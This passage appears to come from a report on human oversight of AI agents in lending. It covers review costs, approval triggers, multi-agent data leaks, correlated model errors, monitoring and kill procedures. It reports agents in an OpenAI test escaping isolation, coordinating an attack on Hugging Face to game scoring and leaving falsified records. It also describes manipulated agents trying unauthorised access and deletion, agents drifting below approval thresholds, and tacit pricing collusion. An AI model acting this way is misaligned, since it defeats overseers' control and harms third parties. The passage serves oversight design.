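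The FSB received more than 100 responses to the draft, from firms such as JPMorgan Chase, UBS, Mastercard and Visa as well as trade associations, campaigners and individuals. The main industry objection was that supervisors might come to treat the guidance as a set of requirements. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) asked the FSB to keep it principles-based and proportionate to the risk, and warned against turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive supervisory expectations. It also feared that different countries would impose inconsistent rules on global firms. In WSBI-ESBG's *Response to Consultation*, savings and retail banks also preferred principles to a highly prescriptive standard.

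The FSB partly answered this objection. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final practices remain non-binding and that firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to risk. But firms have grounds to worry that voluntary advice will become a requirement in practice. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the draft to influence supervisors and advised institutions to compare their governance with it.

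Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, raised the opposite objection. In its *Response to Consultation*, the group found the list of risks comprehensive for a single institution but argued that practices within firms are not enough. That is hard to dismiss, because if 50 lenders buy the same agent and it misreads the same type of fee, each lender's clerks will see only a few odd cases, so nobody will notice that the problem affects the whole market.

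GFMA also wanted more recognition that AI can help firms run their controls. The June draft already went some way towards this. The Asian Banker, in *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, interpreted it as accepting that people cannot monitor every decision an agent makes at scale. The FSB still holds firms and individuals accountable when machines do most of the monitoring. This is fair to a manager who chose the limits and can change them, but much less fair to a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen at a pace set by someone else.

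### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It can lead a clerk to follow a wrong recommendation that the ledger contradicts, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Approval fatigue happens when people have to approve so many requests that they stop reading them.

Automation bias and approval fatigue often occur together, but they have different causes and need different remedies. A clerk with plenty of time can show automation bias on the first case of the morning because the agent's explanation sounds convincing. Showing that clerk the ledger entries before the recommendation might help, but sending fewer cases won't help much. A clerk who distrusts the agent can still suffer from approval fatigue after 50 cases, and then needs fewer cases or more breaks.

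A high approval rate doesn't prove either problem. The banks that nearly always followed SCHUFA's low scores may have deferred to them, or their staff may have examined each application and agreed. The lender would have the same difficulty interpreting its approval rate. If the refund agent is right 99% of the time, so is a clerk who approves everything without reading it.

The lender can measure automation bias with a small experiment. Clerks decide 200 past cases in which the agent was wrong, half with the agent's recommendation on the screen and half without it. The lender mixes in cases the agent got right so that the clerks don't expect every recommendation to be wrong. If the clerks get 80 of the 100 right without the recommendation and 60 of the 100 right with it, the recommendation has lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points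 either way. At six minutes a case, the 200 decisions take 20 hours, plus the time for the added cases.

Approval fatigue is a particular problem in a household, where the user is often the only reviewer. An agent that tidies an inbox might ask permission 40 times in an evening, mostly to move newsletters. By the time it asks to send a bank statement to an accountant, the user may be tapping "approve" without checking the address. A better design would let the agent move messages freely, because the user can move them back, and make it ask only before it makes a payment, deletes something permanently or writes to someone new.

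### Reviewing everything or the riskiest 5%

In the refund agent's case, much depends on which requests people review. All the figures here are assumptions. The agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and the lender's triggers pick out the riskiest 5%, or 500 cases, which contain 70 of those errors. A proper review takes a clerk six minutes, twice the three minutes allowed so far, because the clerk now checks the ledger before reading the agent's reasons. Clerks catch 60% of the errors they see and cost €20 an hour.

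| | Review all 10,000 cases | Review the riskiest 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' time | 1,000 hours | 50 hours |
| Cost | €20,000 | €1,000 |
| Errors among the reviewed cases | 100 | 70 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 42 |
| Errors that take effect | 40 | 58 |
| Cost per error caught | €333 | €24 |

Full review catches 18 more errors, but catching each one takes about 53 hours and costs about €1,056. That is far too much to spend preventing a wrong €30 refund, but it would be worthwhile if the errors were €5,000 payments to strangers.

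Review can easily cost more than the agent. If the model and its software cost ten cents a case, or €1,000 a month, full review would account for about 95% of the combined cost and targeted review for half. A business case that compares the price of the software with clerks' wages but leaves out the cost of reviewers will overstate the savings.

Nearly all the advantage of targeted review comes from the triggers. If the lender picked 500 cases at random, they would contain about five errors, and the clerks would catch three. Errors also become more expensive to catch as review extends to less risky cases. If the next riskiest 500 cases contained ten errors, the clerks would catch six at €167 each. The other 9,000 cases would then contain the last 20 errors, and catching 12 of those would cost €1,500 each. The lender can extend review down the list until preventing an error costs more than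 the harm the error would do to the customer and the lender combined.

Reviewers also overrule some decisions that were right. If clerks wrongly overrule just 1% of correct decisions, full review removes 60 errors but introduces 99, leaving the lender with 139, more than with no review at all. Targeted review would introduce about four and leave 62. Full review reduces the total only if clerks wrongly overrule fewer than about 0.6% of correct decisions. That is hard to achieve in work that calls for judgement, where even experts often disagree.

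This calculation doesn't apply where the law requires a person to take part in a decision. The lender has to review every such case, even one that looks safe.

### What happens when reviewers tire

The comparison so far assumes that clerks stay equally alert over time. If those reviewing everything tire and catch only 30 of the 100 errors, they stop fewer than the 42 that fresh clerks find in the riskiest 500. Full review stops more errors only if its reviewers catch more than 42% of them.

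But clerks on the smaller queue can tire too. Suppose every clerk catches 60% of errors in the first hour of the day and ten percentage points fewer in each later hour. Full review needs about eight clerks working six hours a day, 20 days a month. Their catch rate falls to 10% by the last hour and averages 35%, so they catch 35 of the 100 errors. One clerk can review the riskiest 500 in two and a half hours a day, catching an average of 52%, or 36 of the 70 errors in that group. On these assumptions, targeted review catches about as many errors in about a twentieth of the time.

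Real clerks won't tire at such a steady rate, but full review is also more tedious because errors are rarer. A clerk who reviews everything sees 60 cases a day and encounters about three errors a week. On the targeted queue, one case in seven is wrong, so the clerk encounters three or four errors a day, which makes it easier to keep looking carefully.

A second reviewer can help, but usually by less than if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. If two clerks each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, or about 59 of the 70 errors in the riskiest cases. But both clerks will miss any error that leaves no trace in the records they can see, for example because a colleague granted a goodwill credit by phone and never wrote it down. If 30% of errors are like this and each clerk still catches 60% of the total, together they catch only about 69%, or 48 errors.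 The benefit shrinks further if the second clerk can see that the first has already approved.

### Setting the triggers

The amount is the easiest trigger to write, and the June draft used it for payments. It works poorly alone when the worst mistakes involve little money. If the largest 5% of refunds contained only 15 of the 100 errors, clerks would spend the same 50 hours and catch nine. A lender would do better to combine several triggers:

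| What the trigger detects | Example | The mistake it may catch |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | The agent proposes telling a customer that she has no claim | A wrong refusal that she never challenges |
| Total amount | A third refund to the same customer in a month | Many small payments that each pass the limit |
| Recent change | A new type of fee, or a new version of the agent | An old rule applied where it doesn't fit |
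| Disagreement | Two runs on the same case give different answers | A decision that came out right or wrong by chance |
| The customer's situation | The case system shows payment difficulties | A small error with serious consequences |

The last trigger involves sensitive information that the refund agent doesn't need. The case system can send the case to a clerk without giving the agent the reason.

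Software outside the agent should apply the triggers for approval wherever possible. An agent that has misread the ledger may be fully confident, so a rule that escalates only the cases the agent doubts will miss the mistake. The agent can add cases to the approval queue but should not be able to remove any.

Some actions should need approval every time. In a case study that DIGIT describes in the final report, a large life insurance company tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The refund agent has no reason to do either, so the lender should block both. If a firm's agent needs to delete files, a person should approve each permanent deletion, because reviewing it afterwards would be too late.

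A trigger can also become less useful over time. If the agent learns from past cases that refunds of €49 go through at once while refunds of €51 wait a day, it may begin to favour the smaller sum, even without anything like an intention to evade the rule. The lender should therefore look for refunds that cluster just below the limit. Its monthly sample of reworked cases should also include some that met no trigger. In the worked example, the 9,500 cases that met no trigger contain 30 errors, and a lender that looks only at escalated cases would never learn what those errors have in common.

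### What makes a review real

A clerk needs evidence that did not come from the agent. If the approval screen shows only "Duplicate late fee, refund €80, confidence 96%", the clerk can judge whether that sounds plausible but not whether it is true. A better screen shows the fee entries straight from the ledger, the missed payment behind each fee, any earlier refunds, and when the customer last changed her account details. The clerk records a decision before the software reveals the agent's. This takes longer, so the example allows six minutes.

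The FSB mentions confidence scores as one way to prevent overreliance, since a low score can prompt a closer look. But a high score may discourage one. The lender should hide the score until the clerk has decided, unless its own tests show that the agent's confidence is lower when the agent is wrong.

Clerks' workloads have to leave them the review time set out in the procedure. A clerk with a target of 20 cases an hour has three minutes for each. The FSB recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, a tired clerk will approve. The software could prompt for a short reason in both cases.

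Clerks also need the power to refuse, which means that a refusal stops the payment at once and nobody blames the clerk for the delay if the refund later proves correct. If a manager routinely reverses refusals in order to clear a backlog, clerks will soon stop refusing.

The lender tests whether all this works by mixing known errors into the queue. The payment system blocks payment on them even if a clerk approves. The errors should come from mistakes the agent has really made, with its own persuasive explanations attached. If clerks catch 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, their true catch rate is between about 36% and 81%, a range too wide to be much use. If they catch 60 of 100 over five months, the range narrows to between about 50% and 70%. Staff should know that the tests exist. If the lender uses them mainly to punish people, clerks will probably refuse anything unusual, and more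 customers will wait for money they are owed.

Counting overrides takes less work, but what the count shows depends on the queue. A careful clerk who reviews every case, 300 a week, and catches 60% of errors will find nothing to refuse in about one week in six, because errors are rare. A firm that investigated every reviewer with a perfect approval record would therefore often accuse the wrong people, though a hasty reading of the FSB's advice on rubber-stamping might suggest such investigations. On the targeted queue, an equally careful clerk would refuse about ten of the week's 125 cases, and the chance of refusing none is less than one in 50,000. A week without refusals on that queue means that the clerk has stopped checking or that the agent or the triggers have changed.

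The FSB also recommends using overrides to improve the system. This is useful if the lender treats them as evidence about which refunds it owed. But an agent that simply learns which requests people approve could raise its approval rate with more persuasive explanations, without making any decision more accurate.

### A reviewer who almost never refuses

Suppose the lender also lets the agent propose compensation payments of around €20,000, and a manager approves 200 of them a year. In two years the manager has refused one. A developer suggests removing the approval step because it delays customers and almost never changes the outcome.

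One reason to keep the manager's review is that it has saved more than it cost. At six minutes each, 200 reviews take 20 hours a year, which comes to €1,200 even at €60 an hour, while the one refusal saved €20,000 over two years. If the manager had caught nothing in 400 reviews, the true rate of bad proposals that the manager would recognise could still be as high as about 0.75%, or three every two years. The next model or a new type of claim could raise that rate. People who regularly examine cases also keep the skill to take over when the agent fails. DIGIT lists workforce deskilling among the risks the FSB identifies, and clerks who have not decided a case in two years may struggle to decide 500 on the day the agent stops.

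The argument against asking a person to approve an agent's actions is that it may look like protection without providing any. A manager who approves almost every request may refuse only an obvious mistake that a simple rule would also have stopped. Colleagues may relax other controls because they think somebody is checking, and the manager gets the blame when a payment goes wrong. Pointless requests also use up attention that the manager needs for important ones.

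The lender can settle much of this disagreement by planting errors for the manager to catch. If the manager catches most of them, the approval step works and refusals are rare because the agent is doing well, so the lender should keep the step for payments it couldn't recover. If the manager misses most of them, the lender should first try to improve the review, for instance by showing better evidence on the screen. If that fails, it should stop relying on the manager's approval and either set exact limits in the payment system or take the task away from the agent. The lender can drop the approval step for small refunds it can afford to get wrong, and check monthly samples instead.

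## Overseeing several agents together

A clerk who approves a refund sees only the final proposal. If several agents prepared it, they did most of the work in messages to each other, where they may have disclosed data or made mistakes that the proposal doesn't show.

### What changes when agents divide the work

Suppose the lender replaces its refund agent with three. An intake agent reads the customer's letter, a ledger agent checks the fees, and a payment agent requests the refund. If they exchange six messages per case, they send 60,000 a month. Reading those at 30 seconds each would take 500 hours, the same as checking every refund by hand, so in practice nobody reads them.

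Using several agents also makes it harder to tell who authorised what. If the intake agent writes "customer verified, please refund €30", the payment agent may treat this as an approval, although no clerk has seen the case and the intake agent has no power to approve anything. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte warn that agents may start privileged actions without clear authority, and that one agent may assume another has completed a step that never happened. Here, the payment and ledger agents might each assume the other has checked for an earlier refund.

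Errors can spread in the same way. In one of Deloitte's examples, an agent that checks customers' identities learns a false rule, and the agents that look for money laundering then rely on its results. Agents can also exceed a limit together while each one respects it. If a €120 refund needs approval and a €40 one doesn't, three agents can each pay €40 without approval and without breaking a rule. Goss and colleagues reason about what could happen and don't report cases, but researchers have measured how much data agents pass to one another.

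### What AgentLeak found in internal messages

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive details, but the task needs only three. The study ran each scenario on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with two, a coordinator and a worker. It counted a leak whenever an unneeded detail appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory.

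| Model | Runs that leaked in the final answer | Runs that leaked in internal messages | Runs that leaked only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

A single agent leaked data in 43.2% of its final answers. Dividing the work between two agents lowered that rate, but the two agents leaked data somewhere in 68.9% of runs. Someone who checked only the final answers would have seen an improvement and missed the leaks elsewhere.

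The reported figure, that an audit of final answers misses 41.7% of violations, is too low because it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Of the runs that did leak, the audit would miss about 60%. It would do worst on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks safest because it rarely leaked in its final answers. The audit would miss nearly nine in ten of that model's leaking runs.

A leak in this sense can happen inside the lender, without any outsider seeing the data. For example, the intake agent might send the ledger agent a customer's whole letter, including the passage about her illness. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat this as a breach of data minimisation, and as a risk because the letter is now in more places from which it could reach an outsider.

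The exact percentages are uncertain. In a smaller sample without attacks, agents built with four popular software frameworks leaked in 28% to 35% of internal exchanges. The researchers attribute the higher figure in the main test to its simulated attacks, but the runs without attacks in that test leaked just as often, at 69.3%. They also call their results lower bounds because their detector misses some leaks. But it also wrongly flags 4.8% of harmless passages, and a conversation between agents may contain many more passages than one answer, which would give more chances for false alarms. Newer models may behave differently, and a group of ten agents may not leak at the same rate as a pair.

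The finding about defences is more useful to a lender. A filter on final answers removed 98% of the leaks in those answers but none of the internal leaks. An instruction to respect privacy cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the agents' messages and shared memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents then completed 73.9% of their tasks, down from 78.6%, mostly because some tasks needed the data that the filter removed. If the lender's completion rate also fell by 4.7 percentage points, clerks would have to take over about 470 more cases a month, or nearly 24 hours of work.

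### Why a second agent adds less protection than it seems

A lender might use one agent to check another. If each misses 10% of incorrect refunds and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if the second misses 60% of those the first missed, together they miss 6% (0.1 × 0.6).

The 60% is realistic for current models, at least on one kind of task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The models were right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The chance that two of them are both wrong is therefore roughly:

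0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.048

Dividing this by 0.08 shows that when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. The models come from three companies, so buying the checker from a different company doesn't solve the problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the same pattern in a much larger set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Unlike the 60% above, this figure doesn't measure how often a second model errs where the first did. Because models that err together often give the same wrong answer, a lender can't treat matching answers as confirmation. The errors of more accurate models were more alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than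 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

Adding more reviewers helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. He estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

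Here, k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 cases and were wrong in 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

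Confidence also does not reliably expose shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that in an exploratory test of 46 questions, four models all got the same six wrong, and that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

A weaker model can be a more independent checker, but it also raises more false alarms. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, smaller models that anyone can download shared few errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07) but were right only 66% of the time. By the same arithmetic, such a model would miss about 45% of a leading model's errors instead of 60%, while disputing about a third of the correct decisions. Clerks at the lender would face more than 3,000 false alarms a month.

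The lender would do better to give the checker different evidence. If both agents read the same summary of a letter and the summary gets a fee date wrong, both will accept the error, but code that looks up the fee in the ledger will catch it. None of these studies involved payments, so the lender should also measure how often both agents miss the same errors in its own cases. If the first agent misses 50 out of 500 known errors, the lender can run those 50 past the second. A checker that misses 10% of all errors should miss about five of the 50 if its mistakes are independent of the first agent's. If it misses 30, it offers much less protection than its overall accuracy suggests.

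### Herding and collusion in shared markets

Agents at different firms can affect one another without communicating, because they act in the same market. One risk is herding, in which many firms do the same thing at the same time. Suppose 20 funds each let an agent sell up to €10 million a day of a share that normally trades €100 million a day. If two agents sell, the market can absorb the sales. If all 20 react to the same news by selling as much as they are allowed, they try to sell €200 million in a day, and the price may collapse even though every agent kept to its limit.

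The similarity between models makes this more likely. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would have left out only 0.3% (0.75^20). Part of the gap is harmless, since good recruiters would also reject the same unsuitable people. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to try, and a borrower would have few other lenders if they all relied on similar agents.

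Tacit collusion means that firms keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two firms share 100 customers equally and earn €10 a month from each, or €500 per firm. One firm could cut its price, win all the customers and earn €900 for a month. But if its rival responded with a much deeper cut, and the price war left each firm earning €200 a month for the next three months, the first firm would make €1,500 over the four months instead of €2,000. A pricing agent that learns by trial and error can discover that such cuts reduce its total earnings and stop making them, even if nobody told it to collude.

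Simulated agents can learn to collude. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested simple learning programs that set prices against each other. Profits rose about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with two firms, and 56% of the way with four. The programs punished a price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually returned to high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents running on GPT-4 also reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes to the wording of their instructions made a large difference. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji), simulated traders learned to trade less aggressively, which raised their joint profits.

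There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over directly to real markets. The simple programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, with the same few rivals and stable demand. Real firms face new competitors, changing costs and customers who bargain, and their rivals may use different software. Some simulated agents may also charge high prices only because they have learned badly. The evidence on trading is mixed too. Goss and colleagues list collusion between trading agents as a risk, but the study they cite for it is subtitled *Competition without collusion*. Language-model agents are a more immediate concern than the older programs because they don't need such long trial and error.

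UK regulators take both risks seriously but haven't written special rules for them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that firms using similar AI could take increasingly correlated positions and amplify a shock, and that AI could facilitate collusion or market manipulation without its human managers intending it or knowing about it. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan AI-specific rules and would rely on its existing framework. That framework works when one firm's agent manipulates a price, because the firm is responsible for it, but works less well for herding, since each firm may have followed every rule. Tacit collusion is similarly difficult because competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms, but generally not similar prices that each firm reaches independently.

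### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents nevertheless began to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, and they were looking for ways to get a passing score. METR found that the attack seemed mainly intended to discover how the scoring worked.

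The agents organised themselves quickly, with more than 50 joining the exchange within a few hours of its first message. One agent later handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of that work. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tests by running experiments that produced information for the rest, and together the agents achieved things that none could have managed alone.

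The incident shows that overseers have to test whether agents are isolated, because the designers may not know about every route between agents. It also shows the weakness of inspecting agents one at a time, since a reviewer who read a single record could have seen an agent break a rule without learning that hundreds of others were working on the same project. The records were not fully reliable either, as about 7% of those METR examined contained small falsified passages.

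The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They studied only agents that had joined the exchange, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so their figures don't measure how likely an agent is to join. Refund agents, which have no hacking task, are much less likely to attack anyone. But they may well share a folder or a database, and agents can exchange unplanned messages wherever one can write and another can read.

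### Moltbook's exposed database

An insecure platform can put every agent that uses it at risk, as happened with Moltbook, the social network for agents mentioned earlier. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. This exposed 1.5 million keys, which would have let a stranger impersonate any agent on the site, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained passwords or keys for other services, so accounts elsewhere were also at risk. Fortune (2026) reported the exposure on 2 February, a day after Moltbook finished closing the gaps.

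Intruders' ability to change posts was arguably worse than the leak. The agents that Liu and colleagues placed on Moltbook became more cautious after reading its posts, but an intruder could have altered the posts to teach them something else. The agents also could not have known who wrote the posts. Wiz counted only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and the site could not tell whether an agent was really a person with a script. A lender has no good reason to let its refund agents learn from a site like this.

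### Controls for a group of agents

Each agent should have its own login, with only the permissions it needs for its part of the work. The payment agent should accept fee results only from the ledger agent, and the checkpoint should still look up the fee itself. A message from an agent should never count as an approval. If a clerk has approved a case, the payment system can verify the clerk's signature directly, no matter how many agents have handled the request since.

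The agents should communicate only through channels that the lender logs, and they should not be able to alter the log. They can exchange short forms instead of free text, with only the case number and the fee date and reason taken from the letter. A form has no space for the customer's illness, and software can check it before delivery. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents' logs often held sensitive details, so the log can record which fields an agent sent without copying their contents. To test for unplanned channels, the lender can place a harmless marker in one agent's files and check whether it appears in another's.

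When agents pass data to each other, the labels must go with it. Information-flow control protects a customer's letter only while the letter is labelled confidential and untrusted. If the intake agent summarises the letter and the summary arrives without those labels, the payment agent may treat the letter's unverified claims as verified facts. The messaging software should therefore attach the labels, since an agent might leave them out.

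Finally, some limits have to apply to the whole group. If the three agents each had the original daily limit of €10,000, they could pay out €30,000 a day. The lender should set one limit on the agents' combined payments and another on their combined payments to each customer, so that a refund split into smaller ones still goes to a clerk. It can also cap the number of agents running at once and the number of messages they exchange on one case. If a normal case takes six messages, one that reaches 20 should go to a clerk, because the agents are probably stuck in a loop or doing something the lender didn't ask for.

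## Monitoring, stopping and repairing

Limits and approvals let some wrong actions through, whether one agent does the work or three. The harm then depends on how soon somebody notices, how quickly they can stop the agent, and whether the records show which customers need help.

### What the log must contain

Suppose a customer complains in June that she never received a refund the lender says it paid in March. The agent has had a dozen releases since then, so nobody can find out what happened by asking the current one. The lender needs a record made at the time:

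| What to record | Example | What the lender can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The customer's request and the manager's mandate | What the agent had to do and what it was allowed to do |
| Version | Release 14, with its model, memory and tools | Which other customers the same version served |
| Data read | Two fee entries and the account status, at 10:02 | Whether it used the right records and opened any others |
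| Tool calls | A request to pay €30, and the payment system's reply | What the agent did, and what it tried and failed to do |
| Approvals | The rules the checkpoint applied, or the clerk's name and what the screen showed | Who agreed, and to what |

The harness and the payment system should write the record of each case, and the lender should treat the agent's own explanation only as a claim to check. Rerunning the case can't replace the record, because the agent may act differently the second time. If several agents share the work, every message and payment in a case needs the same case number, or the lender won't be able to join the agents' logs.

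A household often has no such record. An agent that logs in with its owner's password leaves no separate audit trail, according to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). If the agent moves money to the wrong account, the bank's records show that the customer made the transfer. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America is working with agent providers to avoid cases where customers can't trace money an agent has moved.

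### Keeping sensitive data out of the log

The lender can log a reference, such as "read fee entries 8841 and 8842", and leave the contents in the ledger, so that the log doesn't become a second copy of the customer database.

A reference is not enough if someone later changes the ledger, so the log can also hold a hash, a short code that software calculates from the entry's contents. If the entry changes, the code no longer matches. But an ordinary hash protects short pieces of data poorly. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a thief could calculate the code for every one in under a second and see which matches. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret that the lender stores elsewhere.

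Sometimes an investigator needs the actual text, for example to see whether a customer's letter contained hidden instructions. The lender can keep such text in a separate encrypted store for a limited time, say 90 days, and require two people to open it. If each customer's text has its own encryption key, the lender can destroy that key when it has to erase the text, which makes the text unreadable without altering the rest of the log.

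If a customer complains after the 90 days, however, the lender may know which letter the agent read but not what the letter said. The retention period should therefore reflect how late customers usually complain.

### How monitoring finds trouble

Even a complete log is useful only if someone checks it. Monitoring means checking the log while the agent works, mostly with software that raises an alarm when a figure leaves its normal range.

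The rate of spending is the easiest figure to watch. The refund agent makes about 267 small refunds a day, which is five or six every ten minutes on average, even if they all fall within eight working hours. An alarm set at 20 refunds in ten minutes would almost never go off by chance, and an agent making 20 a minute would trigger it within a minute. A billing error that prompts hundreds of customers to write at once would also trigger it, but the lender would want to know about that too.

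Some slower faults show up in the daily count of refunds. If the agent normally issues about 267 refunds a day and a new instruction turned 50 daily refusals into refunds, the count would rise to about 317. When requests arrive independently, a daily count of 267 typically varies by about 16 (√267), so the rise would stand out on the first day. If the agent instead refunded the wrong fee 50 times a day, the count would stay the same, and only a clerk reworking a sample of cases would find the fault.

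For personal data, the lender can monitor the number of records the agent opens per case, which may rise even when every refund is correct. Refused requests are also worth tracking, because a well-designed refund agent should seldom request data it isn't allowed to see.

A sequence of actions can be suspicious even when each action is normal. Changing the account on file and paying a refund are both routine, but a change followed an hour later by three refunds suggests that someone has taken over the account. The lender should also check immediately when an agent is refused an action and then tries it through another system. Agents often do the same job in a different order, so the lender should list the few combinations that could do harm and raise an alarm for those, not for every new sequence.

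Agents also abandon tasks without notice. For example, a tool stops responding, the run reaches its token limit, and the customer's request stays open with no error message. The lender can catch this by reconciling totals. If 10,000 requests came in and the log shows 9,940 paid, refused, escalated or still in progress, 60 are missing. With a time limit on each case, the lender would find them sooner.

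### The loss before a stop

The number of actions an agent takes before someone stops it is its speed multiplied by the time that takes. Multiplying this by the share that are wrong gives the number of wrong actions, and multiplying again by their average value gives the loss:

loss = actions per minute × share wrong × average value × minutes to detect and halt

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 8,000 small refunds come to about 0.185 a minute. The table shows the loss for the agent's usual 2% error rate, for a faulty instruction that makes 20% of refunds wrong, and for a fault that makes the agent reopen old cases and pay 20 wrong refunds a minute.

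| Situation | Refunds per minute | Share wrong | Average value | Minutes to detect and halt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual errors, found after a month | 0.185 | 2% | €30 | 43,200 | €4,800 |
| Faulty instruction, found after a week | 0.185 | 20% | €30 | 10,080 | €11,200 |
| Runaway agent, noticed by a person | 20 | 100% | €30 | 45 | €27,000 |
| Runaway agent, halted by software | 20 | 100% | €30 | 2 | €1,200 |

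An automatic halt would save nearly €26,000 in the runaway case but would do nothing about the faulty instruction, which never makes the agent pay out unusually fast. A daily ceiling of €10,000 would stop the runaway agent within 17 minutes even if nobody noticed. If the lender halted the agent but not the payment queue, 100 queued refunds would add another €3,000 to the loss.

Rare large payments need a separate calculation because the average value doesn't show them. The formula also can't give a loss of privacy a monetary value, although it can be used to count the people affected. For example, an agent that wrongly opens one customer's record a second will have opened 2,700 customers' records after 45 minutes.

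### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of automated software losing money quickly is that of Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012. Knight used ordinary trading software, not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function, so when customers' orders arrived that morning, the eighth server ran the old function. It was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and never retested the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

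Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, and ultimately lost over $460 million. That is about 89,000 trades a minute and a loss of about $115 a trade. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so someone checking the trades one by one might have found nothing odd.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old function. Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. The SEC found that including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the event.

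Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the server with those entering it. The same kind of reconciliation would find the refund agent's missing cases.

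A lender's refund agent could not lose money nearly as fast as Knight did. Even the runaway agent in the table loses only €600 a minute, while Knight lost about $10 million a minute. But Knight's staff were watching a live market and still took 45 minutes to stop the losses, so a lender should not assume that its clerks would stop a runaway agent in five. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

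### Stopping the agent

Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A lender should therefore stop the agent first and look for the cause afterwards, in this order:

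1. Block the agent's payments and outgoing messages at the systems that carry them out. This works even if the agent ignores or never receives an instruction to stop.
2. Revoke its logins and tokens. An approval signed a minute ago may remain valid for another nine, and a runaway agent could hold 200 of these, worth €6,000, so the payment system must reject them as well.
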